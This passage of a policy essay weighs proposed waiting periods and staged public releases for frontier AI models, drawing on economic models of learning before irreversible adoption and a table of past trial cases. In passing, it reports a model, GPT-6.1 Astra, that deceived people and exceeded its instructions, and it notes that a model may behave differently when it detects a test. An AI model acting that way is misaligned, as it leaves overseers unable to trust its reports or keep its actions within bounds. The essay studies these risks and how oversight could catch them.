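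Patel's argument is convincing for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived people and exceeded its instructions, but less so when the danger comes from users. An obedient model might be safe with vetted researchers and disastrous with the public. Suppose one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon. Among 100 million users there would be about 100 such people, and among 2,000 employees there would almost certainly be none. Stopping those 100 requires safeguards that a company may not need for its own staff, so, contrary to Patel's claim, the problems of public release are not simply a subset of those of internal use. The attack on Hugging Face shows that internal use also endangers outsiders, but in a different way.

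Another premise is that public use exposes faults and so helps companies improve alignment. Millions of users will find rare failures that a test team misses. But Patel suggests that the public version might sensibly refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models. Ninety days of public use would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it does that research. Nobody has shown that good behaviour with the public predicts good behaviour inside the company.

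AdamYedidia (2026) makes a similar objection in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one, and Patel's essay made him more favourable to public release. But he doubts that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor.

Patel also expects releases to alert the public and governments. ChatGPT did alert schools within weeks, whereas few people outside the field acted on OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. But Anthropic alerted software companies to Mythos without offering it to the public, so general release isn't the only way to give a credible warning. Amodei's embedded evaluators could inform governments about a dangerous model without giving criminals access to it. Release is more clearly useful for revealing effects that depend on ordinary use,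 such as emotional dependence or the loss of office jobs, because an evaluator inside the company would not see them.

Patel also claims that his rule would stop the leading company from accumulating too much power and would weaken the race between companies. Without it, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because safeguards, legal work and training for everyday tasks make release expensive, and a company may earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first. He cites an estimate from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026.

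As progress speeds up, a constant gap in time between models means a larger gap in ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. At that rate, a model 90 days behind is about as far behind in ability as one 180 days behind used to be.

Patel's rule would limit this gap in research, but it would not give the public equal power. As he states it, the rule restricts only the use of a model to build its successor, so a company could still use an unreleased model for its own cyber operations or political strategy. Public release might also help rivals copy the model's behaviour, which could intensify the race.

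The rule would also create an incentive to release models too early. The 90 days start only on release, so every week a company spends improving its safeguards beforehand would delay its own research by a week. A company in a close race might release a model before its misuse protections were ready. Someone outside the company would need to decide when a model was fit for release. Amodei's proposed law could provide that check, because it would let the government block both public releases and internal use.

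### Too little, infeasible or self-serving

Lifland calls the waiting period a good first step but thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

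Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His disagreement with Lifland depends largely on how long it will take to solve alignment. If it takes one year, the work might fit within American companies' lead, though the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December. Ten years of work would not fit, however carefully those companies spaced their models.

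In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Anthropic says it leads a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a strategy that also speeds up the race to superintelligence. But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should remain liable for harm.

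Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day experiment. He argues that even if six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost control, and nobody made any progress during the waits, Anthropic would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should slow down whether or not its competitors do.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. After the company called in June for a way to slow or pause AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), pointed out that a pause is convenient for a company that already earns billions, since its revenue would continue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares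 jumped on news of the November delay.

A rising share price does not show why Amodei made the decision, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The suspicion of self-interest is a better reason to reject voluntary promises than to reject a law, because Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment whenever it likes but could not end a legal waiting period enforced by outsiders.

### Whether 90 days is long enough to adapt

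Under Amodei's version, most people could not see the model during the wait, so they could start adapting to it only if the company or its evaluators described it to them. Under Patel's, they could start on the day of release. Ninety days would have been enough for some responses to earlier technologies, but not for others.

| Response | Time taken | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a collision | 22 days | Yes |
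| New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks | About a month | Yes |
| Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox found with Mythos | Under seven weeks | Yes |
| California's legislature passed its law on companion chatbots | About seven and a half months from the bill's introduction | No |
| Open-source maintainers fixed flaws reported under Glasswing | 12% fixed after seven months | No |
| Economists reported a gap in young people's employment | Almost three years after ChatGPT's launch | No |
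| American schools wrote policies on generative AI | Most principals still reported none after three years | No |

In each of the quick cases, one organisation already had the authority and the means to act. Acting quickly did not guarantee a good decision. New York, for example, reversed its block within months.

Comparing each response with a single wait can understate the time available. A legislature doesn't have to start again whenever a new model appears, so it could use the time gained from several waits. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain only about four months in total, a little over half the time California's legislature took to pass one law on chatbots.

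## Which conditions made a first stage informative

A four-month delay is useful only if people learn or prepare during it. Economists have studied the value of such delays since the 1970s, first for decisions about developing wild land and recently for AI. Their models help explain why an early stage sometimes changes what happens next but often doesn't.

### What waiting is worth when a step is irreversible

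Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. The OECD adds that, for this argument to hold, the step must be irreversible and there must be a chance to learn more before taking it. Without that chance, waiting only postpones the benefits.

Suppose a technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful, so full release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. But if everyone will know in a year whether the technology is harmful, society can wait and release it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is 6 more than it would be worth if society learned nothing in that year.

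Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat it as a correction for a common mistake: people replace an uncertain outcome with its average and forget that they can decide later with better knowledge. Society should still release the technology now if the extra year of use brings in more than 6.

All of this assumes that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning and contrasted it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off California, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning about environmental harms was often independent. They also pointed out that when learning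 requires development, the right policy depends on how much development is needed.

### Whether time or use teaches more

Economists writing about AI have had much the same disagreement. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. With probability μ, the new technology will cause a disaster at some unknown date, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology:

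$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

λ is how often such a disaster would strike if one is coming. Suppose μ starts at 20% and the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. After five years without a disaster, μ is still 16%, and after twenty it is 8%.

Because learning is slow and mistakes may be permanent, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the possible damage is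 small, a technology that improves faster should instead be adopted sooner.

They also find that private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest ChatGPT in secondary schools as an example of a step that may be irreversible. The 2026 moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles show that districts can reverse it, at least in their own classrooms.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and gets a different answer. In his model there are two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share x of the economy that has adopted AI. If no harm appears, the estimate of μ falls to

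$$\frac{\mu(1-x)}{\mu(1-x)+(1-\mu)}$$

With no adoption, nobody learns anything, so waiting has no value. Gans finds that if people can reverse adoption, the need to learn favours adopting AI sooner, even for a regulator who is somewhat pessimistic about it. If they can't reverse it, an optimistic regulator should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn from.

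With the earlier numbers and both periods counting equally, Gans's model gives full adoption at once if adoption is reversible and two-thirds adoption in the first period if it isn't. The two-thirds stage is so large because, in the model, a trial covering 1% of the economy would detect a harm only 1% of the time. That is often far too pessimistic. The experiment in Turkish high schools needed only about 1,000 students to find a loss of learning. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style essay, Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments.

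Each side is right about some harms. Internal tests exposed GPT-6.1 Astra's deception without any public use. But Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes appeared only once its cars drove on freeways, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists worker replacement as a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Neither model covers emotional reliance on ChatGPT, where use produced the evidence but only OpenAI could see it. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that the evidence reaches whoever makes the decision.

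Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop that assumption. In their model, a company learns both from use and from the passage of time, and it can know more than the regulator does. Some side effects become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. They show that the regulator should set an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, and revise it as evidence comes in. Of all the policies they consider, this one has the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately knows and however much it stands to gain. A company that sees a danger the regulator has missed can still expand more slowly than the cap allows.

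Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, which matters because companies can ignore a threat they don't expect anyone to carry out. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can enforce the cap, and none of the three models includes a rival outside the regulator's control who releases the same technology anyway.

### When a first stage is worth its cost

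Now add a first stage to the technology that was worth 2. The stage costs 0.5 in delay. If the technology is harmful, the stage detects the harm with probability 0.8, and stopping the release at that point limits the loss to 1. Let w be the probability that detection actually leads to withdrawal. If there are no false alarms, staging is worth

$$8 - 0.5 - 0.2\,\big[0.8w \times 1 + (1-0.8w)\times 30\big] = 1.5 + 4.64w$$

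The answer depends heavily on w. Small changes to the example show what else matters.

| Scenario | Value |
|---|---|
| Full release at once | 2.00 |
| First stage, with withdrawal 90% of the time after detection | 5.68 |
| The same, but half the time a rival releases an equivalent anyway | 3.59 |
| First stage, with withdrawal 10% of the time after detection | 1.96 |
| The same, but the stage always detects the harm | 2.08 |
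| First stage, with withdrawal 10% of the time, but adaptation halves the harm of full release | 4.72 |

If withdrawal follows only 10% of the time, the stage is slightly worse than no stage at all. Delay and information gathering both reduce its value, and society usually releases the harmful technology anyway. Better science hardly helps, since even perfect detection raises the value by only 0.12. Staging becomes better than no stage once the withdrawal rate, w, exceeds about 11%.

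The example also quantifies Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose a longer stage raises detection from 80% to 95%, but so many people come to depend on the technology that w falls from 90% to 50%. Staging is then worth about 4.3 instead of 5.7, before counting the extra delay. If the stage also produced a false alarm for one safe technology in ten, and the regulator withdrew the technology in 90% of those cases, the average loss would be 0.72.

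The last row of the table is the strongest version of the AI companies' argument. Even if nobody would ever withdraw the product, a stage is valuable if people use the time to make its release less harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension of their model, where a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but more slowly at larger scale. Such adaptation requires people with the means to act and enough time before the capability becomes available elsewhere.

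### The cases compared

To produce good evidence, a stage should have a question set in advance and a comparison group or a denominator, such as miles driven. Outsiders need data that the developer doesn't control. The people in the stage should resemble later users, and the harm has to appear before the stage ends. Somebody must then be able to enforce a stop. If the aim is adaptation, those who need to adapt must have the means and enough time to do it. How much time they have depends on the length of the stage and the lead time.

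The table applies these conditions to the main cases. A dash means the condition doesn't apply or there is too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Question set | Comparison | Independent data | Typical users | Harm appears in time | Enforceable stop | Means to act | Enough time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British farm trials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two of three crops refused |
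| HeartSheet | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full approval refused |
| Californian robotaxis | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permits suspended or narrowed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Launch cancelled |
| US accelerated approval | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some drugs withdrawn, often late |
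| European conditional licences | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few complete removals |
| Project Glasswing | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Fast repairs by companies, slow ones by volunteers |
| ChatGPT and companionship | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Safeguards improved late |
| Chinese policy experiments | Partly | Partly | – | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Results flattered the policies |
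| Opower | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | – | Early trials overestimated savings |
| Individual Budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | No | Yes | Yes | Minister decided before the results |
| London facial recognition | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Trials led to routine use |
| GPT-2 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Full model released |
| ChatGPT in schools | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Next model released after 15 weeks |
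| GPT-5.6 | – | – | Yes | No | No | Yes | – | No | Released after 13 days |

The main difference between the cases in which evidence changed a decision and those in which it didn't was whether someone could enforce a stop. Robotaxis and London's facial recognition trials both operated on public streets among ordinary people, and both made visible mistakes. But California's regulator could suspend a robotaxi permit, whereas the London police decided for themselves whether to continue. The Individual Budgets trial had a stronger design than HeartSheet's study, but its results could no longer stop the policy.

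The accuracy of a first stage's results depends on whether it has a comparison group and typical users. Whether anyone acts on those results is a separate question. China's central government could drop any policy it tested, but it relied on results from unusually prosperous places. Opower's trials show that random assignment doesn't make a sample representative. If the sample is biased, the power to stop a release lets an authority act more decisively on a wrong conclusion.

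The clear successes also shared a condition that is not on the list, which is that few people depended on the product when the evidence arrived. HeartSheet had few patients, the modified crops grew only in trial fields, robotaxi passengers had alternatives, and GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users. Makena and GPT-4o were much harder to remove, although the FDA and OpenAI had the power to remove them. Some of the apparent effect of an enforceable stop may therefore come from acting while the stage was small or the product was easy to replace.

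Several cases don't fit these conditions well. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with no independent access to the data and no outside authority, so a developer can sometimes stop itself. GPT-5.6 had an outside authority but no published criteria, so we can't tell from its release whether the government would have refused a worse model. HeartSheet was removed more because of its expiry date than because of its study. Glasswing was mainly meant to get software repaired, which a programme can do without informing any decision about release. The table omits Europe's adaptive pathways pilot because the pilot ended before any of its drugs reached the market.

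There are also far too few cases to establish a rule. Evidence clearly stopped or restricted something in only four of the 15 cases, and eight conditions might explain why. The conditions tend to occur together, because a regulator that can stop a release can usually also demand data and keep unapproved copies off the market. Every case marked "yes" for enough time comes from outside generative AI, so the cases can't show how much of the AI companies' poorer record is due to competition and how much to the absence of a regulator.

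The rows also differ in how many decisions they cover, from 344 for accelerated approval to one for HeartSheet. Many of the cases are well known because something went wrong. Anyone who fills in such a table already knowing the results will also tend to find the pattern they expect. Successes are hard to recognise when the evidence was reassuring, because a developer that continues on the strength of good results looks the same as one that would have continued anyway, unless it said beforehand what would have made it stop.

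### What the proposed waiting periods would need

Of the conditions for an informative first stage, the waiting periods proposed in late 2026 best meet those of independent data and means to act. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, much as supervisors sometimes are in banks. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. Evaluators with this access would have helped with emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

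Anthropic has also given some of its own staff time to act. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment.

Choosing what to observe is a bigger problem. A waiting period rules out the use that worries Amodei, so it is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's learning by waiting than to Gans's learning by use. Evaluators could set the model realistic research tasks without adopting the results, but a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Dwarkesh Patel's public release would not provide the missing evidence, because the typical user for this risk is an AI researcher inside the company.

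The proposals are also vague about when to stop. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Neither this commitment nor OpenAI's 2019 promise to reconsider the GPT-2 schedule if it found problems specifies which results would be bad enough to change the schedule. Amodei's proposed law would be stronger because a government agency could lengthen the wait, but the agency would also need criteria. In the worked example, a company or agency that acts on only one warning in ten gains nothing from the stage.

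Amodei calls his waiting period a speed limit, but it only spaces the steps out, whereas the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend caps the size of each expansion. A company could respond to a waiting period by making fewer, larger jumps between models, which would make the lessons from one model less likely to hold for the next. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Slowing down helps only if the driver can see far enough ahead to stop, and larger jumps would give a company less warning.

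Companies control time less than any other condition. Open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a 90-day wait could use up most of the companies' lead unless rivals also had to wait. Unreleased models probably have a longer lead, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests how to make a waiting period more informative. A law could require the same two tests during the wait, one of whether the model stays within what it is authorised to do and one of whether it reports honestly. The embedded evaluators could run both tests on AI research tasks, and the wait could lengthen automatically if the new model did worse than its predecessor. The company would then have to show that the model was fit to help build its successor, much as Terumo had to show that HeartSheet worked.
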